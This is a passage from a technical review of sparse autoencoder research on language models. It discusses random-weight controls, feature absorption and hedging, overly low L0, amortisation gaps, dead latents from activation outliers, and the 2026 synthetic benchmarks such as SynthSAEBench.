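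They trace this to the training data. Some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others, so an SAE lowers its average error most by memorising the frequent ones. Reconstruction error was indeed lower for more frequent tokens.

Their remedy is a lookup table that adds a learned vector for the current token $t$ to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_D z + b_D + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

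With the table, the latents no longer have to encode the token. SAEs with the table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents, and fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token presented alone. In a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), the table raised the average for TopK SAEs from 1.7 to 3.0. Dooms and Wilhelm note that the sample is small, but the increase is consistent with their other results.

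Later work suggests that in trained networks, latents tied to exactly one word occur mostly in early layers. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million latents from five models and reports that those active on one vocabulary item and its variants are concentrated in layer 0. This is compatible with the higher figures from Dooms and Wilhelm, who also counted latents that respond to other things as well as a token. In the random Pythia networks, by contrast, latents stayed tied to tokens at every depth.

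*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests a method that looks for features in an activation's raw coordinates, without an SAE, on randomly initialised networks. With random weights, none of 175 features reached the required score of 0.75 on Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did on Mistral 7B. The random models' average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 were still above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that survive random projections. Random networks therefore don't make every feature-finding method look successful, and the result depends on how much a method's scoring rewards detecting tokens.

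### Comparing the three random-weights controls

The studies of the one-layer transformer, the board-game models and the Pythia models each have some measurements that separate the random network from the trained one and some that don't, though they are often cited as if they disagreed.

| Control | Random network clearly lower | Random network about equal or higher |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | Predicting which next tokens a latent promotes | Predicting where a latent is active |
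| Chess and Othello models | Rebuilding the board | Telling whether the player still has a queen |
| Pythia models | Token entropy in late layers | Average fuzzing score |

Differences in what the scores measure explain most of this pattern. A latent that detects a token scores very well when the task is to predict where the latent is active, but badly when the task is to identify what is on a square, because the relevant move may be thirty tokens back and later moves may have changed the square.

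The Othello control even allows a rough numerical check. Just before White moves, the last token names the square where Black has placed a disc. A latent that detects this token identifies one disc with certainty and nothing else. In a position with $n$ discs, getting only that one right gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

Over a full game, the positions after Black's moves have 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 63 discs, and the average is about 0.085. Karvonen and colleagues measured a reconstruction score of 0.08 for the random Othello model. The agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the SAE on that model found token latents, as the Pythia SAEs did, and that the board score was low because those latents reveal little about the board. The same reasoning explains the even lower score in chess. The chess model reads one character at a time, and the character just before White's move is always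 the same, so detecting it reveals nothing about the position.

Model size is a weaker explanation. The gap between trained and random networks closed as the Pythia models grew, but in the one-layer transformer, the smallest network, the random version was ahead on the score closest to fuzzing. The chess and Othello models have a residual stream as wide as Pythia-70M's, so size can't explain why their random versions did so much worse than the random versions of larger models on a different score. Size may still matter within the Pythia family through the size of the SAE's dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm found that each latent in a larger SAE responds to fewer tokens, which would make it easier to describe.

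Heap and colleagues suggest another reason for the board-game results. Sparsity in language lines up with meaning, because a concept like "serendipitous" rarely appears, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. We can test the role of rarity with the board data. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 768 board properties, or 4%, hold at once. In Othello, the average property holds about 27% of the time. If rarity helped SAEs on random networks, chess should have been easier than Othello, but it was harder. Among the strategic properties, the random chess model failed on en passant captures, which are rarely available, and did well on the queen, which players nearly always have.

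The part about meaning holds up better. In language, a rare word and a concept often share a token, so a latent for the word "serendipitous" looks like a latent for the idea. Board games are a harder test for a random network because no single token in a game record means "there is a knight on f3". The knight may have moved on or been captured.

### What is a random network a null model for?

One can argue that the scores are too weak to show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, which is what researchers use them to show. A score that is just as high for a random network can't support that claim, even if the judge was right about every latent. A new SAE design could also raise its average score just by producing more token latents.

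The opposing view is that the SAE worked correctly. A random transformer carries the identity of each token forward, so a latent that is active on "Stark" correctly describes something in that network. A judge who accurately predicts when it is active has made no mistake, and a low score would have been wrong. Heap and colleagues allow for this reading, saying that SAEs might be faithfully interpreting the simple computation that a random network performs.

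Random transformers can also do more than copy their input. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding layers and left everything else random. The models could then do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers, balance parentheses and recall associations. This is good evidence that random layers contain usable computation, but using it requires embeddings trained for those layers. The random Pythia models had either random embeddings or embeddings trained for other weights, so we can't assume that they were doing arithmetic.

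A random network is a proper null model for the claim that training produced a latent, but a poor one for the claim that activations contain readable directions, because its own activations contain some. Testing the second claim requires a null model that destroys token identity, as the Pythia control did. Fuzzing scores collapsed only in that control, so they can show that a latent is readable, but a high average score can't show that training produced the latents.

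### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Researchers still disagree about whether the latents from a random network describe that network correctly. If the latents do, SAEs trained on it from different random starting points should find the same ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations with different seeds, and counted a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to its own was 0.7 or more. On the trained model, about 52% of latents were stable, and about 10% reappeared in almost none of the other SAEs. When they trained SAEs the same way on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds, though detection scores could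 still be high.

This counts against the view that the SAE simply recovers the random network's features. It isn't decisive, because these SAEs had 16,384 latents and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. With about three tokens per latent, each SAE has to leave tokens out or group them, and how it does so may vary between runs. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had about five latents per token, so they might be far more consistent across runs.

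SAE latents can also vary between runs when the data contains real features. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues built 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although in tests of this kind the SAEs recovered much of the shared subspace.

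Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a difference between the dictionaries of SAEs trained on random and trained models. They measured how much a linear reading of one direction picks up from all the others, as a multiple of the lowest average possible for a dictionary of that size. Random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065 in all ten layers tested. Published SAE dictionaries and some MLP weight matrices together ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Training the model therefore leaves a trace that is measurable without text descriptions. But this doesn't tell us whether the SAEs on the random model were accurate, because if its token vectors are random, an accurate dictionary of them should look random too.

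In a random transformer, averaging a token's activations over many contexts gives the direction that a correct latent for that token should have. To test SAEs directly against this ground truth, one could train several with more latents than the vocabulary has tokens, compare their decoder directions with these averages, and check whether each latent is active on nearly every occurrence of its token. Close matches would mean that the SAE had described the random network correctly. Poor matches with high fuzzing scores would mean that the judge gives high scores to latents that are wrong even about a network this simple.

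The lookup table from Dooms and Wilhelm offers a complementary test. If token identity made the random transformer's latents readable, an SAE trained on that transformer with the table should have few readable latents left. In an SAE trained the same way on the trained transformer, the latents that remain readable would be much better candidates for something the model learned.

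## Small synthetic models that explain how SAEs go wrong, 2024 to 2025

Starting in 2024, researchers returned to synthetic data to find out why SAEs trained on real models miss properties that a linear probe can read from the same activations. Comparisons with random networks can reveal that a score is weak, but they can't explain these misses. In 2022, the Conjecture team had tested whether an SAE could recover hundreds of features. Many of the newer toy models have only two to five, few enough to follow each one, and add a single complication to data that SAEs otherwise handle perfectly.

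### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) started with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when active. One was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features exactly, as long as they activated independently of one another.

The team then let one of the rarer features (the child) be active only when the common one (the parent) was, just as the word "short" can occur only where "starts with S" is true. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. But the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent added both the parent's direction and the child's. This is feature absorption, which produces latents like "mammal except pig".

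The SAE's gain from absorption can be calculated for a parent feature that is active on 10% of inputs and a child feature that is active on 3%, always together with the parent. The true dictionary has one latent for each feature, while the absorbed dictionary has one for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, absorbed dictionary |
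|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 3% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so they differ only in sparsity, and the loss is lower for the wrong one.

Gradient descent can also get there by small steps. Let $f_p$ and $f_c$ be the two directions and let $\delta$ measure the degree of absorption. The parent's latent reads the direction $f_p - \delta f_c$ and writes $f_p$, while the child's latent reads $f_c$ and writes $f_c + \delta f_p$. When both features are present, the latents have values $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

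$$(1-\delta) f_p + (f_c + \delta f_p) = f_p + f_c$$

This is exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. The average sum of the latents' values, which the L1 penalty measures, is

$$0.07 + 0.03\,(2 - \delta)$$

The penalty falls steadily from 0.13 to 0.10 as $\delta$ rises, so there is no barrier between the true dictionary and the absorbed one. The derivation lets the child's decoder column grow longer than 1. If the columns must have length 1, the child's latent must equal $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct the sum, and the penalty at full absorption is 0.112, which is still below 0.13.

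Absorption also occurs in less tidy data, but it becomes partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent was sometimes weakly active alongside the child's, correcting the amount of the parent's direction in the reconstruction. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the child's presence reduced the parent's latent from 1.00 to 0.67 rather than to zero. BatchTopK SAEs showed the same pattern even though they have no L1 penalty, because they limit the number of active latents and absorption makes room for another one within that limit.

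To find evidence in language models, the team used a spelling task, because a program can check the answers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and examined Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for that model. One latent appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" it is inactive and a latent for that specific word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the linear probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activates strongly enough to contribute a similar amount of the S direction.

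Deleting the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the team removed the probe's direction from the latent before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model got the first letter from the absorbed component rather than from something else in the latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates. They tested only one spelling task, and in Gemma only layers 0 to 17, because in later layers attention has already moved the letter information to the position where the model answers. How often absorption affects concepts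 such as deception is therefore unknown, which is a reason to worry about using a latent to detect them.

### Feature hedging

Absorption occurs when the SAE has a latent for each of the two features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) instead trained an SAE with only one latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first, more common feature exactly. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent tilted towards the second, with a component about a quarter as large as its component along the first.

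A short calculation reproduces that quarter. In their data, the first feature $f_1$ is active alone on 20% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on 5%. Suppose that the latent reads and writes one direction of length 1, at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, and ignore the biases. The average squared error is

$$0.3 - 0.2\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

A latent that matches $f_1$ exactly has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.050. The minimum error is 0.038, at an angle of about 13 degrees, where the second component is 0.24 times the first. When $f_1$ is alone, tilting the latent adds error that grows with the square of the angle, so a small tilt adds almost none. When both features are present, tilting reduces the error in direct proportion to the angle. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the overall error.

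Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas sparsity causes absorption. A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove hedging when the features were hierarchical. It did help when they were positively correlated but not hierarchical, because the tilt toward the second feature then makes the latent active on more inputs. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent picked up a *negative* amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again did not help. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the positively and negatively correlated cases.

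A wider SAE therefore has less hedging but more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which have low absorption in the SAEBench comparison, have more hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, the two errors nearly cancelled when the team reduced the weight on the inner dictionary's loss to 0.25. On Gemma 2 2B, a smaller reduction in the weight improved several of the SAEBench scores but not all. A single weight can't balance every pair of features, because the right weight depends on how often the two features occur together.

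The evidence for hedging in language models is less direct than for absorption. The team trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and continued training both versions. If the old latents had included parts of features that the new latents represented, their directions should have lost those parts. The team measured how much the old latents' directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. The result was largest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and still above zero at 65,536.

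Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because further training probably moves latents mostly along directions in which activations vary a lot, and new latents tend to lie along those too. Part of the score may therefore not reflect hedging. More persuasive evidence comes from an example in which the team added a single latent to an SAE, and it came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

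### Setting L0 too low

An SAE can have enough latents but be limited to using too few of them at once. Most comparisons of SAE designs treat L0, the average number of latents active per input, as a free choice and plot reconstruction error against it. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this practice on data with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features' activations were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 features were active at a time.

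A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it learned some mixtures, though many latents were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features. An SAE built by hand from the true directions and limited to the same L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions.

The true dictionary does badly because it must leave out about six of the eleven active features entirely. A mixed latent captures a little of what is missing. The paper's proof uses a smaller case, in which an SAE may use only one latent at a time. One feature is active alone on 40% of inputs, and both features are active on another 40%. A latent for only the first feature misses the second whenever both are active, so its average error is 0.4. A latent halfway between the two has an average error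 of 0.2. The second feature never occurs alone here, so the absorbed dictionary from the previous toy model would have no error.

Because of this reversal, the SAE with the true features looks worse on the plots than the trained one at every L0 below 11. A researcher who had found a training method that recovers the true features would see a worse curve and discard the method. In 2022 the Conjecture team had found that SAEs with too weak a sparsity penalty can reconstruct well with the wrong directions. The newer result shows that too strict a limit on L0 can even make the wrong directions reconstruct better than the right ones. The problem arises only below the true L0, but nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

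Longer training would not help, because minimizing the loss moves the SAE away from the correct solution. In a model with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. Positively correlated features were mixed in with a positive sign and negatively correlated ones with a negative sign. Uncorrelated features were not mixed. (The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, but it leaves out the SAE's biases, which may explain why the uncorrelated features did not mix.) In the larger model, an SAE that began training with too low an L0 did not fully recover when the team later raised it to the correct value, although one that began with too high an L0 did recover.

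The team looked for the right L0 without knowing the features by computing the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix features share components, which raises this average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing on more than 100 tasks worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the team concluded that most are too sparse.

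The agreement between the two measures is evidence against using a very low L0, but it doesn't identify a precise target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the curve was nearly flat over a long range on one layer of Gemma. The spelling results from *A is for Absorption* also suggest a different range, since the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer. There may be no single correct L0. At 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that it was too high for some latents and too low for others.

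### Right directions, wrong activations

The three failures so far distort the dictionary. Even a perfect dictionary leaves the encoder with a second job, working out which features are active in a given input. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows the difficulty in one equation. If the activation is $x = \sum_j z_j d_j$, where the $d_j$ are the true directions with length 1, then comparing $x$ with direction $i$ gives

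$$d_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j$$

The sum is the interference that superposition causes.

Sparse coding, the older method that SAEs developed from, handles interference by searching separately for the best sparse explanation of each input. An SAE replaces that search with one fixed formula, a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU. Statisticians call this kind of shortcut amortised inference, and the accuracy lost by using it is the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only when the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

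O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder of this form can't close the gap completely. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When feature 2 is active alone, latent 1 must stay at zero. The ReLU makes this easy, because feature 2 may push latent 1 below zero by any amount.
2. When features 1 and 2 are both active, their effects on latent 1 add up before the ReLU. Latent 1 then has the right value only if feature 2 contributes exactly nothing.
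3. The same holds for every pair of features, so each latent must respond to its own feature and be completely unaffected by all the others.
4. With more features than dimensions this is impossible, because a matrix can't extract more independent readings from an activation than the activation has dimensions.

The theorem is a worst-case result that rules out exact recovery of *every* sparse combination. The team notes that earlier proofs of success for similar encoders concern typical combinations or approximate recovery. The theorem does not establish how large the gap is in practice.

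Their experiments measured this by separating encoding from dictionary learning, using 16 features in 8 dimensions with three active at a time. They paired each latent with one feature and scored each method by the correlation between true and estimated feature strengths. When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, without using a dictionary, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary and trained only the encoder, the larger network again did better than the SAE's encoder, but searching for the feature strengths separately for each input did best.

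When the methods had to learn everything, sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10% on both the strengths and the directions, so poor detection seems to harm the dictionary too. Part of sparse coding's lead on strengths may come from the SAE's ReLU, which can't output negative values. The team describes drawing the strengths from a normal distribution, which would make half of them negative. The network with the hidden layer has the same restriction, so the restriction doesn't explain that network's advantage over the SAE.

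More data does not seem to help the SAE. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs with sparse coding on 100 features in 47 dimensions, with ten active at a time. It reports that sparse coding's correlation score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples, and that the SAEs never matched sparse coding.

The evidence from language models is limited. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Latents from an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder had a median auto-interpretability F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. But random transformers can also yield high auto-interpretability scores, and the team did not run a control on one. Sparse coding, the best method on synthetic data, did no better than the ordinary SAE on GPT-2, which the team attributes to poor tuning. A stronger encoder may also improve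 reconstruction without finding the true features, as one tested in *SynthSAEBench* did.

### Activation outliers and dead latents

Identical SAE settings gave almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structure. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traced the difference to activation dimensions whose values are large and nearly the same on every input. In 2022 the Conjecture team had taken dead latents as a sign that the dictionary or the penalty was too large, which can't explain why the same settings gave such different results on the two models.

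Before training, a latent with encoder direction $w$ receives

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every input. Suppose that one dimension always has a value near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of $-0.01$ on that dimension starts 10 below zero, and hardly any input can lift it above. A latent with a weight of $+0.01$ is active on everything. Most latents have their fate settled before training starts.

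The team measures the imbalance as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. If the varying part is roughly normal, the share of latents that the ReLU keeps at zero on all of 100,000 inputs is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$, about a third at $\gamma = 10$, and approaches a half. In a TopK SAE many more latents die because the same few win every competition. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the share can approach 99%.

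Synthetic activations with a chosen $\gamma$ followed the ReLU formula closely. Across 454 combinations of real model and layer, $\gamma$ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two kinds of latent death at the start of training. Training can revive latents that the ReLU has silenced, but only as the SAE's bias slowly approaches the mean. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% were still dead after two million steps.

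Subtracting the mean beforehand removes the cause. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, this raised the MMCS with the true features from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, a protein model, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents matched 73. Centring was not enough for the genome model Evo1. Four of its 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance, which leaves few latents able to compete.

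The finding matters less for language models, because Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But it affects how to interpret other tests, since an SAE that fails on synthetic data with a large mean may have failed because of preprocessing. A failure of that kind is weak evidence that SAEs can't find features.

### Do the toy models assume what they show?

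The researchers built the conditions for failure into these models, such as parent and child features or too small a budget, but not the SAE's response. They also checked what happens without those conditions. SAEs recovered independent features perfectly, and correlated ones once the SAE was wide enough. Centring the activations left almost no dead latents. The result hardest to dismiss as built in is the SAE that started from the true features and moved away from them, because the right answer was available from the first step.

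The toy models are also easier than language models in most respects. Apart from the tests of the encoder, many of them have perpendicular features and therefore no superposition. Adding superposition doesn't fix the SAE's errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put their 50 features into 40 dimensions, the similarity between decoder directions was still lowest near the true L0. In a smaller model with overlapping features, the SAE still mixed correlated features.

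The objection is stronger when someone uses a toy model to make a claim about language models, because the toy model's conditions must hold there too. Researchers can measure $\gamma$ in any model. Hierarchy is certain for spelling, since "short" starts with S by definition, and the deletion experiments show that the model uses the absorbed direction. Correlated features are almost certainly common. Researchers infer from indirect signs that SAEs are too narrow or have too low an L0, because both claims depend on a true number of features that nobody knows. It is also unclear how often a language model produces combinations of features that the encoder's single matrix multiplication can't separate.

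A model with five features also cannot predict how much damage each failure does, or what happens when several occur together. Absorption and hedging partly cancelled each other out in the Matryoshka example, and a low L0 encourages both absorption and mixing. Measuring their joint effect requires synthetic data that combines hierarchy, correlation and superposition, with far more features than anyone could follow by hand.

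## Synthetic tests at larger scale, February 2026

In mid-February 2026, two teams released synthetic tests with thousands of features instead of a handful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues packed independent features tightly into 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that combines superposition with correlation and hierarchy, the conditions behind hedging and absorption in the small models. Matryoshka SAEs did best on SynthSAEBench in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, but worst of the four designs that Korznikov's team ran on it.

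### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Earlier synthetic tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that this had made the tests too easy. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually near 1. About 20 features were active at a time. In one version of the data, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in language models, and ran from one input in 16 down to one in about 316,000.

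The team set the SAEs' size and sparsity to the true values, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the chance formula gives a best match of at most about 0.40, so a match of 0.8 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

| Share of features recovered | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
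|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU each found 3 of the 3,200 features when all features were equally frequent, and Matryoshka found one. Yet the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance on that data and 71% on the long-tailed data. The team compares these figures with the roughly 80% that SAEs explain on real activations.

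In 100 dimensions, an SAE does not need the true features to reach an explained variance of 0.67. Among 3,200 random directions, the best match for a vector of pure noise typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, so subtracting that direction's contribution removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this on the remainder leaves less than a tenth of the squared length after 20 steps. Twenty directions chosen from 3,200 can therefore fit almost any vector in this space. An SAE fits less well than this search because it has to choose all its latents in one step.

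### What TopK's success implies

The data is also hard because the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 = 0.45$ along the direction of an inactive one, almost half the strength of an active feature. On any given input, around fifty inactive features look as strong as a typical active one. In the 2022 Conjecture data, the interference was only about a sixth of the average strength.

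The test is fair, at least when all features are equally common, because features can be recovered from such data. A TopK SAE, which has the same one-step encoder as the others, found all but a few of the 3,200 directions. It must often have been wrong about which features were active on a particular input, but the errors apparently averaged out over many inputs.

BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying its budget of 20 latents to the batch average instead of to each activation. Inputs in this data usually have between about 15 and 25 active features, so the flexible budget should, if anything, suit them better. A drop from 99.9% to 0.1% after such a small change suggests a problem in BatchTopK's training. Korznikov and colleagues similarly guess that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable here.

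One could start a BatchTopK SAE at the true directions and check whether it stays there. If it does, ordinary training failed to reach a good solution that exists. If it moves away, as the SAE in *Sparse but Wrong* did, the problem is the objective itself.

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gave TopK little weight. Its abstract reported 9% recovery at an explained variance of 0.71 and concluded that SAEs "fail at their core task". The main text covered BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and described their near-total failure on equal frequencies as a fundamental limitation of current SAEs. TopK's 99.9% on the same data was in an appendix, which treated it as an artefact of the simplified setting. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version instead reports that three of four designs recover 7–9%, and concludes that strong reconstruction does not guarantee recovery. The experiment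 supports that conclusion, but not the original claim about SAEs in general.

### Which features the SAEs missed

The 9% figure gives a feature that is active on one input in 16 the same weight as one that is active on one input in 300,000. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most frequent features. If we assume that they found exactly the most frequent fraction $q$, the share of all feature occurrences that these account for is

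$$1 - e^{-9.9q}$$

because the frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For BatchTopK's 9% this gives about 60%, and for TopK's 43% almost 99%. Measured by how often the SAE has a latent for what is present, TopK did very well on the long-tailed data and BatchTopK did moderately.

By the same arithmetic, BatchTopK would find only features active on at least about one input in 40, and TopK only those active on at least about one in 1,100. Many concepts that someone might look for in a language model are surely rarer than either cutoff. More training data might help with the rarest features, but a feature active on one input in 100 already has plenty of examples, and three of the four designs missed it.

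### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

The standard model in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose random directions for the features, pushed them slightly apart, and fixed them for good. Each activation then takes four steps:

1. **Candidates.** Draw a normally distributed number $g_i$ for every feature, with correlations between the numbers. Feature $i$ becomes a candidate if $g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is its intended probability and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
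2. **Hierarchy.** Switch off every candidate whose parent is off. If several children of the same parent are still on, keep one at random.
3. **Strength.** Give each remaining feature a strength of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is random normal noise and $\mu_i$ lies between 4 and 5. Scale a child's strength by how strong its parent is relative to the parent's average.
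4. **Sum.** Add up the directions multiplied by their strengths, and add a fixed bias vector.

The threshold in step 1 lets features be correlated while each keeps its own frequency. A feature with a probability of 0.4 has a threshold of 0.25, and one with a probability of 0.0005 has a threshold of 3.29. If their underlying numbers tend to be high together, they pass their thresholds together more often than they would by chance. This construction is a Gaussian copula. The probabilities follow a power law between 0.4 and 0.0005, so a few features are common and most are rare. The generator raises the children's probabilities beforehand to compensate for the candidates that step 2 removes.

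About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, and siblings exclude one another, as "poodle" and "golden retriever" do under "dog". The hierarchy matters much more than the correlations, because a child feature never occurs without its parent, while the correlation between the underlying numbers of two features is typically only about 0.05 with the benchmark's settings.

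On average 34 features are active, so the interference along an inactive feature's direction is about $\sqrt{34/768} = 0.21$ of a typical feature's strength, less than half the level in Korznikov's data. The benchmark also has more structure than that data. The team matched the length of the activations to that of a layer in Pythia-160M.

They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. No SAE of that size can find every feature, and the scores account for this.

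### Matching each latent to one feature

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares decoder directions $w_j$ with true directions $d_i$. An assignment method called the Hungarian algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature, in the way that makes the total similarity as high as possible. The score is the average over the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

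Here $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ is the number of features. Unlike MMCS, MCC penalises an SAE for learning the same direction twice. If three of an SAE's four latents match features exactly and the fourth duplicates one of them, the duplicate has to be paired with a different feature, and their similarity is only at chance level. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, that similarity is about 0.16, so the MCC is 0.79.

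The detection score, ground-truth F1, tests the encoder. It pairs each latent with the feature whose direction is most similar, treats the latent as a classifier for that feature, and averages the F1 scores over all latents. Chance adds little to the score because most features are rare. For a feature active on 1% of inputs, a latent that is always on would have an F1 of 0.02. Several latents can be paired with the same feature, so *SynthSAEBench* separately reports the fraction of latents that don't share their feature with another latent.

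An SAE can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, MCC rose in every design and F1 fell. They reason that very strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while very weak ones are harder to tell from interference.

### Results by design

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million activations each, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds. For most designs, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the plots, so the differences between designs are not noise.

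Matryoshka SAEs scored best on MCC and F1, the two measures of true features, but ranked near the bottom on explained variance, which measures reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, had the best explained variance but did poorly on MCC and F1. JumpReLU came slightly below BatchTopK on the feature scores at high L0, which surprised the team because the two designs are closely related.

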